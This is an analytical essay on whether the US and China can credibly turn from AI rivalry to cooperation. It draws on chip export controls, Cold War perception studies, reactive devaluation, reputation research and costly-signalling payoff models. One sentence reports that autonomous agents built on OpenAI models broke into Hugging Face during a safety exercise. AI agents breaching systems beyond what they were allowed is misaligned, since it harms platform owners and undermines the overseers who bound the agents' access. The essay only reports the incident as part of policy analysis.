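# Can AI powers credibly turn from confrontation to cooperation after years of hostile rhetoric?

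## Who cast whom as a rival in AI, and what cooperation is now on offer?

Most of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in the United States and China. For several years officials in each country have described the other's progress in AI as a danger, and since 2022 the US government has limited which chips Chinese companies may buy. In 2026 the two governments began talks about AI's risks, and the head of at least one American AI company that had long warned against China said that he would need Chinese cooperation. The people making these offers often issued the warnings themselves, and most have not retracted them.

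Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has both cast China as a rival in AI and described plans to cooperate with it. On 8 September 2026, he told an audience in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" and that America's large defence budget would not protect it, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Nine weeks later, in New York, he described a new dialogue with China on "superintelligence", a word that normally means AI far beyond human ability but that the Trump administration uses for AI in general. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI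 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a 20 November interview in which he counted a shared rule on human involvement in military decisions among the main achievements of President Trump's trip to Asia, and also said that American labs must keep their lead and that Chinese access to chips has to stay limited.

The journalist Swati Gandhi (2025), in *Trump may visit China in November 2026 to attend Apec Summit*, quoted Bessent a year earlier saying that the two countries would always be rivals and that there were things they could do together, so this is not quite a reversal. The Straits Times report interpreted the September alarm as aimed partly at Americans who were angry about data centres being built near their homes. A Chinese official who wants to know what Bessent really thinks therefore has a warning and an offer, each addressed to different listeners, and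 no obvious way to decide which to weigh more.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

"AI powers" here means the states and companies able to build the most capable AI systems, chiefly the United States, China and their leading developers. In May 2026, Bessent called the US an "AI superpower" and put China a distant second, according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the usual American examples, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are not far behind.

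These companies need compute, the processing power supplied by very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or models to another country. A developer short of compute can save some by distillation, which El Financiero's *EU advierte que ‘no habrá pasado mañana’ si China toma delantera* (2026) describes as training smaller models on the answers of larger, more advanced ones.

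Distillation became a diplomatic issue on the day of Bessent's September warning. The FBI and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using it to copy American models on a large scale, possibly with their government's knowledge. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a common technique can still be used without permission. Bessent argued in Dallas the same day that companies that copy can never overtake the ones they copy from. That is hard to reconcile with the alarm in his other speech, which assumes that Chinese developers could win.

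The remaining terms come from the study of bargaining and war. A promise is credible when the other side has good reason to expect that the promiser will keep it. Sincerity alone doesn't make a promise credible, because the listener cannot see it. Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and that both sincere and insincere speakers could make. Such a statement may well be true, but it should hardly change anyone's mind. Much of what officials have said about AI cooperation is cheap talk, and so is a good deal of the hostile rhetoric.

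In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own defence makes another feel threatened, and the second state responds in kind. This can happen even if neither wants a conflict. American officials restrict China's access to chips to protect their own country. Chinese officials conclude that the US means to hold China down, and they hurry to build their own chip industry. American officials then see that hurry as proof that they were right to worry.

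Distrust can also have two different causes. Suppose a family hires a builder to redo its kitchen, and he wants half the money in advance. If the family does not know whether he is honest, it has an information problem (neither side knows what the other intends), and references from earlier customers can help. Now suppose the builder is a cousin, and everyone knows he means to finish the job. Once he has the money, he may still find a better-paid job and leave the kitchen unfinished. The family now has a commitment problem, which is distrust that remains even when intentions are known, because one side may later gain by breaking its promise. References do not help with this, so the family needs to give him a reason to finish, such as by holding back the final payment until the oven works.

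Both causes are present in the AI dispute. Chinese officials cannot tell whether American talk of safety is meant to reduce danger or to keep the United States ahead, and American officials have the same doubt about Chinese talk of global governance. Even if each government knew the other's current intentions, it would still have to consider what the other would do in three years with a much stronger system.

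### The American picture of China

In mid-2025, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy and a sharp critic of the chip controls, traced the controls to two sources in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review. Researchers who worried about the misuse of AI had come to see compute as the ingredient that governments could most easily restrict. Separately, officials and think tanks in Washington had taken up the idea of "choke points", technologies that a rival needs and cannot easily replace. By Triolo's account, the two ideas merged around 2021 and 2022, and a general worry about bad actors narrowed to a worry about China.

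The first big package of US export controls, in October 2022, covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It also applied outside the US, which drew Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will. The US later added more technologies, changed the performance thresholds and put many Chinese companies on the Entity List, its register of foreign firms that need a licence to buy American technology. In April 2025 it banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within the earlier limits. To the buyers, this seems to show that the US may change a rule even when they comply with it.

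American limits on chip sales to China have loosened as well as tightened, though. By November 2026 Chinese companies with a licence could buy the H200, a stronger chip than the H20. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again by restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres outside China. Three days later Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Planners in Beijing could interpret these events in almost any way, but not as a sign that Washington is content to let China catch up.

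The White House openly framed AI as a race in July 2025, when it published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. It proposed building data centres faster, enforcing the chip controls more strictly and exporting more American AI to allies. It also proposed countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that set rules for AI, which are some of the places where cooperation might otherwise have started.

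Trump has reduced the doctrine to a slogan. On 13 September 2026, reporters asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the US was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He did accept that some guardrails were possible. Asked the same day about Xi's coming visit, he said that Xi wanted to get along and that they would, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. The two remarks do not strictly contradict each other, but the slogan leaves very little for an agreement to do. If the winner takes everything, a promise to cooperate during the race does not cover what happens once someone wins, which on this view is all that matters.

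### The Chinese picture of the United States

Chinese officials mostly avoid talking about winning. They regularly complain that the US wants to contain China and calls this safety. When the Commerce Ministry rejected the distillation charge, it also accused the US of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". State media go further. The newspaper Global Times responded to an American AI executive's essay in September 2026 by calling its proposals a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*.

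On 13 September, the day of Trump's remark, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an essay on social media about what AI could do in the hands of "hostile forces". Citing Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, he wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software weaknesses in bulk and carry out complex hacking, putting China's critical infrastructure at risk. He added that foreign spy agencies were using AI to gather Chinese state data, trade secrets and personal information.

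Much of this resembles what American officials say about Chinese AI. Bessent has said that "dangerous" Chinese models are already in use for cyberattacks. The fear of American systems also has some basis. VOA recounts that in the summer of 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. But Chen also listed threats to China's "political, institutional, and ideological security", a concern the Americans don't share. A Chinese security official may count a foreign chatbot that discusses forbidden subjects as a hazard, while an American negotiator would not. The two governments can therefore both worry about runaway hacking agents and still mean different things by "AI safety".

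Commentators outside the Chinese government can be blunter. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", in remarks carried by NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He said China could use its control over rare earths, metals that much of modern electronics depends on, to prevent it. Gao does not make policy, but by May 2025, Triolo notes, the Chinese government had already responded to US controls by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths.

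Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, describes the resulting position as symmetrical, with each government wanting to prevent the other from holding a choke point over it. She also asked, as Chinese officials are likely to, what an American offer of cooperation would consist of if the US wants help with the safety of frontier models while it restricts China's access to frontier compute. The same question applies to Beijing's offer. In November, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, and in the same week two Chinese ministries objected to the new chip rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

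### Is there a race, and are both sides running it?

Some researchers have long suspected that talk of an AI race does harm whether or not the race is real. In 2018, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at the University of Cambridge, distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of the race narrative. Developers in a real race may cut corners on safety. Talk of a race can have a similar effect without one, because a government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race too. The talk had some basis, since the Chinese government had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030.

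Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. By then the story had narrowed to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Whoever built it first would supposedly gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on the others permanently. He argued that the evidence that China was racing to build AGI was thin, and that American belief in such an effort could help bring it about.

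Triolo's argument is similar but adds a military danger. As either country's companies approach AGI, he writes, nobody will be sure how close they are, and a government that fears losing might consider attacking data centres or, in China's case, moving against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips come from. This could happen even if neither side were ahead, as long as one believed the other was. Triolo's claim that all of China's leading developers are civilian firms with little or no connection to the military is weaker. US officials have justified the controls on the opposite view, and his essay offers little evidence to settle the matter.

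China analysts differ on what the country's leaders want from AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, quoted in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*, says China "very much sees it as a race" and regards AI as a way to maximise power. Lee, in the same article, thinks Beijing's emphasis is on spreading AI through the economy. She says China could gain a great deal of influence by making capable AI cheap and available everywhere, even if the US stays ahead at the frontier. Chinese developers have in fact concentrated on open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt.

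The gap between the two countries' models doesn't show which of these readings is right. Stanford researchers put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, but a country aiming at superintelligence and a country aiming at cheap, useful software could both end up that close. China's chip purchases are perhaps better evidence. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 and attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry. Leaders who thought a few months' lead would decide which country dominates the century would presumably buy every good chip they could. This is suggestive at best, since Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, which the rules of 16 November were meant to stop.

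The two analysts may both be right. Chinese leaders can want first place in AI, and see it as a source of national power, without believing that whoever makes one breakthrough will win everything. Their visible choices fit that description better than an all-out push for superintelligence. But this could change quickly. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, observes that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, and a few more years of hearing that the winner takes all might persuade its leaders to try.

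Two changes of course can be tested against this record, one by governments and one by companies. The governments' shift began at the Washington summit in late September 2026, where Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It continued at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The companies' shift began on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that slowing AI down worldwide would require cooperation with China.

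## Why does a hostile record make a friendly offer hard to believe?

A friendly offer on AI between Beijing and Washington would follow years of hostile speeches and restrictions. Political scientists and psychologists have studied how such a record affects the way people receive an offer, mostly in the Cold War and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Most expect it to make people disbelieve the offer, but they disagree about how much of that disbelief is mistaken. Some doubt that leaders give the record much attention when making important decisions.

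### Dulles and the "inherent bad faith" image

In May 1956 the Soviet government announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. A reporter asked the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, whether he would prefer the men to stay in uniform. Dulles said he would rather have them on guard duty than making atomic bombs.

The political scientist Ole Holsti (1962) argued in *The belief system and national images* that a decision-maker acts on his image of another state, whether or not it is accurate. To study US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles's image of the Soviet Union, Holsti went through more than 400 of Dulles's public statements and found the passages that evaluated the country. He rated them for how hostile Dulles thought Soviet policy was, how strong and successful he thought the country was, and how good or bad he thought it was overall.

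Dulles sometimes saw the Soviet Union as less hostile, but at those times he also tended to describe it as weak or failing. Because he could attribute its good behaviour to weakness, he didn't have to change his view of its intentions, and his overall judgement of it hardly changed. Political psychologists now call this the inherent bad faith model. An observer who holds it presumes that a rival is implacably hostile and treats any sign to the contrary as a trick or a symptom of weakness. Political psychologists have also found it in other cases, such as Israel's early view of the Palestine Liberation Organization.

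Such an image is hard to change because it rests on more than the rival's conduct. Holsti treated it as one part of a belief system, a person's whole view of the world. Dulles's belief system included firm convictions about communism and atheism, which a troop cut could not refute. Public statements are imperfect evidence of what a politician believes, though, and Dulles had reasons to keep Congress and the European allies worried.

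Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, a history of the same years, is a useful check on Holsti. It concludes that Dulles and President Eisenhower did change their perceptions of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but not until 1956, three years after Stalin's death. So even this famously rigid image may have been slow to change rather than fixed. The American and Chinese governments began to change course only in September 2026. If a delay of about three years is normal, continued suspicion in November 2026 is little evidence of whether either government is sincere.

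### How beliefs absorb contrary evidence

Dulles may have been an extreme case, but Robert Jervis thought everyone does something similar. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), he argued that people fit new information into what they already believe, and that this is often sensible. An official who rethought China after every speech would have no China policy. But Jervis thought decision-makers tend to cling to an established view for too long.

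He also suggested that people can absorb contrary information without changing their minds more easily when it arrives bit by bit than all at once. This was an untested hypothesis, but if it is right, it is a problem for cautious diplomacy. A suspicious official can easily explain away a chip licence one month and a warning channel another, and may never have to consider what they amount to together.

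People can doubt a friendly offer without clinging to their old beliefs. Suppose an observer in Beijing thinks there is a 10% chance that the American government sincerely wants to cooperate on AI, and a 90% chance that it wants to exploit China by getting Chinese developers to slow down while American ones carry on. The American president then makes a conciliatory speech. How much should the observer raise his 10% estimate?

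It helps to imagine 100 governments with the same record. On the observer's estimate, 10 of them are sincere and 90 are exploitative. Sincere governments nearly always make conciliatory speeches, say 90% of the time. Exploitative governments often make them too, say 60% of the time, since a speech costs nothing and may lull the listener. (All of these figures are invented.)

| Type of government | Out of 100 | Make the speech | Stay silent |
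|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Exploitative | 90 | 54 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 63 | 37 |

The observer has heard the speech, so he can rule out the 37 silent governments. Of the 63 that spoke, 9 are sincere, or about 14%. The speech has therefore raised his estimate of the chance that the offer is sincere from 10% to 14%. He has reasoned correctly and without prejudice, and he still thinks the offer is probably a trap.

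A different observer, who started at 50%, would end at 60% after the same speech, because 45 of his 50 sincere governments and 30 of his 50 exploitative ones would make it. Neither observer has made an error, and their estimates differ only because they judged the record differently. Silence would have lowered the first observer's estimate to about 3%, because only 1 of the 37 silent governments is sincere. A government with a bad record therefore has to make friendly speeches, but it can't expect them to raise trust much.

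A government that has made one insincere speech will probably make another, so repeating the speech adds almost nothing to its credibility. If every exploitative government instead decided afresh whether to make a second speech, the first observer's estimate would rise to 20%.

Dulles's habit of mind fits into the same table. Suppose the observer believes that exploitative governments make these speeches as often as sincere ones, 90% of the time. Then 81 exploitative governments speak along with the 9 sincere ones, and his estimate stays at 10%. The real damage of a bad-faith image seems to be that, besides lowering the starting estimate, it gives the observer a reason to think a hostile rival would have made the same offer. Only a costly signal, an action that exploitative governments would usually avoid, could raise the estimate much.

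### Two theories of the same rivalry

The observer's 10% depends on what he thinks the earlier hostility was for. Jervis later described two models that officials use, often without noticing, to explain such hostility.

The spiral model adds some psychology to the security dilemma. Each state knows its own weapons are defensive and assumes the other knows this too, so when the other arms in response, that can only look like aggression. On this model, a hostile record largely reflects fear, so a friendly offer deserves a friendly answer, and threats make things worse.

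In the deterrence model, one state really wants to dominate, and it probes for weakness. A friendly offer from such a state is either an attempt to gain time or a sign that pressure is working, and a generous response invites larger demands. Supporters of the spiral model tend to cite the First World War, while supporters of the deterrence model cite the appeasement of Hitler. A policy based on either model can do great harm if officials apply it to the wrong rival.

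Jervis was critical of the early spiral theorists. He objected that they offered few historical cases that their theories explained well, ignored cases in which the use of power had worked, and applied findings about individuals to states without much care. His main objection was that their conclusions came largely from assuming that the Soviet Union was basically content with the world as it was. Anyone who assumed a more ambitious Soviet Union could look at the same arms race and recommend the opposite.

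The same difficulty affects AI. Calling the US–China race a spiral assumes that neither government seeks dominance, and Trump's line that "whoever wins AI wins" makes that assumption harder to defend. China is rushing to build its own chip industry, which either a frightened state or an ambitious one would do. The record that makes each side suspicious is therefore poor evidence for deciding between the models.

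The choice of model also affects what happens after an offer. An American official who believes in deterrence will probably credit the chip controls for China's willingness to talk, and will want to keep them. A Chinese official who sees new controls arrive three days before a summit, as they did in November 2026, may conclude that the talks are a cover. Both could go on for years believing that events had confirmed their views.

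### The same proposal under another name

In the 1980s, Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger at Stanford tested whether people judge a proposal by its terms or by its author. Their team stopped pedestrians in the US and described to each the same plan for drastic cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. They told some that the plan came from President Reagan, some that it came from unnamed policy analysts, and some that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

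When the pedestrians believed that Reagan had written the plan, 90% thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80% when they believed the analysts had written it, and 44% when they believed Gorbachev had. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it.

People can devalue an offer even when it doesn't come from this kind of adversary. Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, also discussed students who wanted Stanford to sell its investments in apartheid South Africa. They rated possible plans more highly when these were hypothetical than after the university had announced one. People may suspect that whatever the other side is willing to give can't be worth much.

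The pedestrians may have been fairly reasonable. Few people can judge a schedule of warhead cuts, and they could sensibly assume that Gorbachev would not propose something bad for his own country. Arms control exists because some agreements benefit both sides, so if the pedestrians made a mistake, it was to then assume that anything good for the Soviet Union must be bad for the United States.

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, used real peace plans from an ongoing conflict. In their first study, Israeli Jews rated a plan that the Israeli government had written lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In the second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had produced it.

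The same study also found that people devalue proposals from fellow citizens. When the researchers attributed a proposal to a dovish Israeli government, Jewish hawks and Arab participants each thought it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves didn't. People seem to discount a proposal more when their politics are further from the proposer's, even if both are from the same country.

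A third study looked at whether people understand a proposal's terms differently depending on who wrote them. This seems likely when a proposal is vague, as AI proposals often are. On hearing Bessent's idea of comparing test methods, an American might picture two teams of engineers swapping notes, while a Chinese official might picture foreigners learning where Chinese models are weak, so they would be judging different proposals.

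It is uncertain how far these findings apply to governments. Ross and Stillinger questioned passers-by, who had a few minutes and nothing at stake. A foreign ministry has specialists who read the text, and it can ask what a clause means and bargain over the wording. Reagan signed a treaty with Gorbachev in 1987 despite the sort of suspicion the passers-by had shown, but Dulles had plenty of specialists and still discounted Soviet offers. The experiments show that an author's name can change how ordinary people judge a proposal. They don't measure how much leaders discount a rival's offer, though leaders who need public approval will have to take the public's discounting into account.

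### The dispute over whether past conduct matters

All of this assumes that leaders judge a rival by its record, which some political scientists have denied. The dispute is mostly about reputation for resolve, the belief that a state will stand firm and carry out its threats.

Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), examined crises before the First World War. He argued that people explain conduct they dislike by the other side's character and conduct they like by its circumstances. We dislike it when an adversary stands firm, so we decide that he is stubborn by nature. When he backs down, we say that he had no choice, so he can do this repeatedly without gaining a reputation for weakness. Mercer was not writing about peace offers, but his argument applies well to them. A rival's threats would affect our view of his character but his friendly offers would not, which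 is close to what Holsti found in Dulles.

Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a serious crisis hardly consult the past. Instead they ask whether the other side has the power to do what it says and enough at stake to want to. Between 1958 and 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, set deadlines for the West to leave Berlin and then let them pass. By Press's account, Western leaders still took his threats seriously, and more so as Soviet nuclear forces grew. If Press is right, old speeches are a smaller obstacle than they seem, because Chinese leaders would judge an American offer by what the United States now gains from cooperating.

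Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo challenged both men in 2015. They compared many countries over many years and found a strong link between how a state had behaved in past disputes and its chance of facing a new one. The link held for good and bad reputations, among states that had only watched the earlier dispute, and after changes of leader. They were less sure that a reputation earned on one issue carries over to another, which limits how far their findings apply to AI, where there is little earlier conduct to go on.

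Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argued in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, that sceptics had missed the effects of reputation because the usual way of looking for them was biased against finding them. One problem is that challengers leave a state alone if everybody knows it will fight, so the crises historians can study are the ones in which reputation has already failed to keep the peace. They also pointed to research on other kinds of dispute, including evidence that governments that make concessions to one group of separatists are more likely to face others.

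A sceptic replied, also in War on the Rocks, that it was not clear their tests measured reputation. This is a fair worry, since a reputation is a belief that others hold and their data recorded what states did. The sceptic also cited Saddam Hussein, who resisted even though the United States had a perfect record of carrying out this kind of threat and he believed it would act against him. Because he did believe the threat, the case is a weaker argument against reputation than it looks, but it shows that belief doesn't guarantee agreement. Chinese leaders could become convinced that an American offer was sincere and still turn it down because they disliked the terms.

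A hostile history may also constrain governments without changing how sincere they think an offer is. *Reputation, History, and War* reports that a crisis is more likely to end in war when the two states have been in conflict before, and also when they have reputations for conflict with others. Part of its explanation is that past conflict limits a government's ability to seek a peaceful way out. A president may believe a rival's offer but be unable to accept it because he has spent years warning voters about that rival.

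The sceptics' case is probably strongest for acute crises, when leaders have every reason to assess the other side's forces and little time to consider its past behaviour. Talks on AI unfold over years, which is closer to what Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied, so the record probably does matter there. But a state can have a strong reputation for resolve, meaning that it carries out its threats, without having one for keeping its promises. Some researchers have also found evidence of reputations for honesty, which would be more relevant, but none of this work deals with promises about a technology that changes every few months.

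It is also unclear whose record counts. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth studied whether reputations attach to states or to their leaders, and scholars increasingly think they attach to both. If so, a new leader can shed only part of the reputation he inherits. Trump and Xi can't shed even that much, because each has been in office for much of the record the other is judging.

### Who is listening, and to what

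Different parts of a government form different opinions of a rival. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Yarhi-Milo compared how leaders and intelligence services judged the intentions of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. Leaders relied on their existing theories and on vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings. Intelligence services mostly looked at military forces, which they had the staff and training to count.

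Personal impressions can be badly wrong. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, came home from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 convinced that he could rely on Hitler's word. But counting weapons is biased toward distrust, because forces change slowly and a state whose leaders have sincerely changed their intentions will look just as dangerous for years.

If the pattern holds for AI, a friendly offer could succeed with a president and fail with his advisers. When Trump said Xi wanted to get along, he was giving his impression of Xi. An intelligence analyst would instead look at how many advanced chips China has and what its models can do, and both will probably keep growing whatever the two men say to each other. The essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, also fits the pattern, because the hacking danger he described would remain even if every American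 official became friendly.

### Whether words leave a mark of their own

The United States has restricted chips and often used hostile rhetoric, and it isn't obvious that the rhetoric did any damage beyond that of the restrictions. The best evidence that rhetoric matters comes from surveys of the public. *Concessions for Concessions Sake* reports an experiment on a representative sample of Jewish Israelis, in which indignant rhetoric made people prefer terms that punished the other side, even when their own side gained nothing from the punishment. Substantial compromises by the rival may then fail to win them over.

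In *Topology of a Gordian Knot*, Assouline and Trager (2015) ran a similar experiment on a representative sample of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. They kept the terms of a settlement the same and varied whether they described the settlement as a negotiating defeat for Israel. The description strongly influenced approval, an effect they linked to a sense of past humiliation and a wish to see the balance restored.

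These surveys measured immediate reactions, so they don't show whether an insult still has an effect five years later. The studies of reputation don't show this either, because they count disputes rather than speeches. Nobody seems to have good evidence on how long the effects of hostile words last.

We might expect governments to discount hostile speeches, which are usually as easy to make as friendly ones. A leader who sincerely wants to cooperate may also need to sound tough at home. If sincere and exploitative governments both talk this way, hostile speeches should hardly change an observer's estimate of whether a government is sincere, just as conciliatory speeches hardly change it.

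Hostile rhetoric does more harm when it supplies a motive for something a government has done. A limit on chip sales could be meant to prevent military use or to hold back a whole country, and it looks much the same either way. An official in the restricted country who hears the other side's president say that the winner of the AI race wins everything has a reason to favor the second explanation. When that president later offers to cooperate, the official can still point to the chip limit and a motive for it, and he will probably remember the motive longer than the wording of the speech.

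If Americans and Chinese resemble the Israelis and Palestinians in these surveys, each government could make an AI agreement more popular at home by presenting it as a defeat for the other. But the other government could read those claims in the press, which would give it another reason to doubt that the offer was friendly.

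## Which actions can tell a real change of course from a bluff?

After the conciliatory speech, the suspicious observer put the chance that the United States was sincere at 14%. Only a costly signal could raise that estimate much further, and how costly it must be depends on how much an exploitative government could gain by bluffing.

An action can distinguish a sincere government from a cheat if it requires giving up more than a cheat would gain from the other side's trust, but less than a sincere government would gain. Suppose a sincere government would gain 10, because trust leads to an agreement it wants, and a cheat would gain 6, because it could exploit the other side for a while before anyone noticed. If a gesture requires giving up 4, both would make it, and if it requires giving up 12, neither would, so the observer couldn't tell them apart in either case. If it requires giving up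 8, only the sincere government would make it, because it would come out 2 ahead while the cheat would end up 2 behind.

This example is convenient because the sincere government has more to gain. If the cheat stood to gain 15, it would accept any loss that the sincere government would accept. Only gestures that hurt a cheat more than they hurt a sincere government could then separate the two. For example, a government that lets inspectors into a factory gives up some privacy, and if it is hiding weapons there, it loses those too.

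### Four ways to pay for a signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which uses money whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Tying hands works better for them on average, but it also makes war more likely, because a leader who has tied his hands may be unable to back down.

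In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that Fearon's two kinds of signal differ both in whether the sender bears the burden now or later and in whether that burden depends on what the sender goes on to do. The other combinations of these differences give two more kinds.

| | Same price whatever the sender does next | Price depends on what the sender does next |
|---|---|---|
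| Pays now | Sunk cost, such as building a military base in an ally's country | Reducible cost, such as building bomb shelters, which repay some of their price if war comes |
| Pays later | Instalment cost, such as running the base every year | Tied hands, such as a public promise that would be embarrassing to break |

Most real signals mix several kinds. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American servicemen from the base at Guantanamo Bay. This was a nuisance, but it would have saved lives if fighting had broken out, so it made his threat to fight a little more believable.

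Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
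| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low-cost signal did no better than a free one, except when the costs were reducible. People may take a small gesture as a sign that the sender would not bear the cost of a bigger one. Even with high instalment costs, a threat did not clearly do better than a free one, perhaps because people discount costs that the sender has yet to bear.

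The apparent advantage of reducible costs is somewhat doubtful, though. When the cost is zero, all four signals are the same bare threat, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the question therefore changed ratings by more than a high cost did in three of the four experiments. At a high cost, reducible costs and tied hands scored almost the same.

These were also threats, and friendly offers are harder to make credible. A government that intends to fight loses little by buying weapons early, since it will use them, but one that intends to cooperate takes a risk when it disarms or sells a rival advanced chips, because it doesn't know whether the rival is sincere.

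### How much trust is enough?

How sure would the Chinese government have to be that America is sincere before it cooperated? Suppose the Chinese government sincerely wants an agreement. Its payoff is 4 if both sides cooperate, 3 if it exploits a cooperative America, 2 if both compete, and 0 if America exploits it. Assume also that America will cooperate only if it is sincere.

If *p* is the chance that America is sincere, cooperating is worth 4*p* to China on average, and competing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. At 14%, cooperating is worth about 0.6 and competing about 2.1, so even a Chinese government that wanted an agreement would turn this one down.

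Now suppose America takes a step that requires a real sacrifice, one that a sincere government would take 60% of the time and a cheat 10% of the time. If 700 governments have made the conciliatory speech, the 14% estimate means that about 100 are sincere and 600 are cheats. Sixty of each group would take the step, so the estimate rises to 50%. That is much higher than the 14% after the speech, but still too low for China to cooperate. After a second step with the same odds, 36 sincere governments and 6 cheats remain. The estimate is now about 86%, and China should cooperate.

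An observer who had started at 40% would have reached 80% after a single step. In this example, America has to take one more step because of its years of threats, which is a fairly modest penalty.

If a government did not take the first step, the observer would lower his estimate of the chance that it was sincere. Of the 700 governments, 40 sincere ones and 540 cheats would hold back, so his estimate would fall to about 7%. A sincere president whose legislature blocked the step would therefore look less sincere than he did before anyone suggested it.

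The jump to 86% assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a cheat who has taken the first is no more likely than any other cheat to take the second. This is doubtful, because a government that has already made one sacrifice for a deception may well make another. If half of the 60 remaining cheats took the second step, 36 sincere governments and 30 cheats would remain. The observer would then put the chance that a government is sincere at 55%, and China should still refuse. It probably helps if the second step requires a different kind of sacrifice from the first, since a government willing to waste money on a deception may not be willing to give up a secret.

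### Kydd's answer to the frightened but sincere

Two governments can want to cooperate but be too frightened to start. Kydd (2000) argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that they can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. He developed the argument in his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

In Kydd's model the two sides meet twice, usually over something minor and then over something important. Being exploited hurts a sincere state and a cheat equally, but only the cheat wants to exploit the other side, so a cheat that cooperates the first time gives up something a sincere state never wanted. The first deal can separate the two if it is large enough that a cheat would exploit it right away and small enough that a sincere state would risk cooperating.

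We can use the payoffs above to work out how large that is. Suppose the first deal is worth a fraction *s* of the main one, and a cheat gets 4 for exploiting the other side and 3 for mutual cooperation. At 14% trust, about one in seven possible rivals is sincere.

- A sincere state that cooperates first gets 4*s* from the sincere rival and nothing from the six cheats. It then knows who is who, and gets 4 + 12 = 16 in the main deal. If it competes from the start it gets 15*s* and then 14. It will take the risk as long as *s* is below 2/11, or about 18%.
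- A cheat that pretends to be sincere gets 3*s*, and then 16 by exploiting the rival it has fooled. If it competes from the start it gets 16*s* and then 14. It will not bother to pretend as long as *s* is above 2/13, or about 15%.

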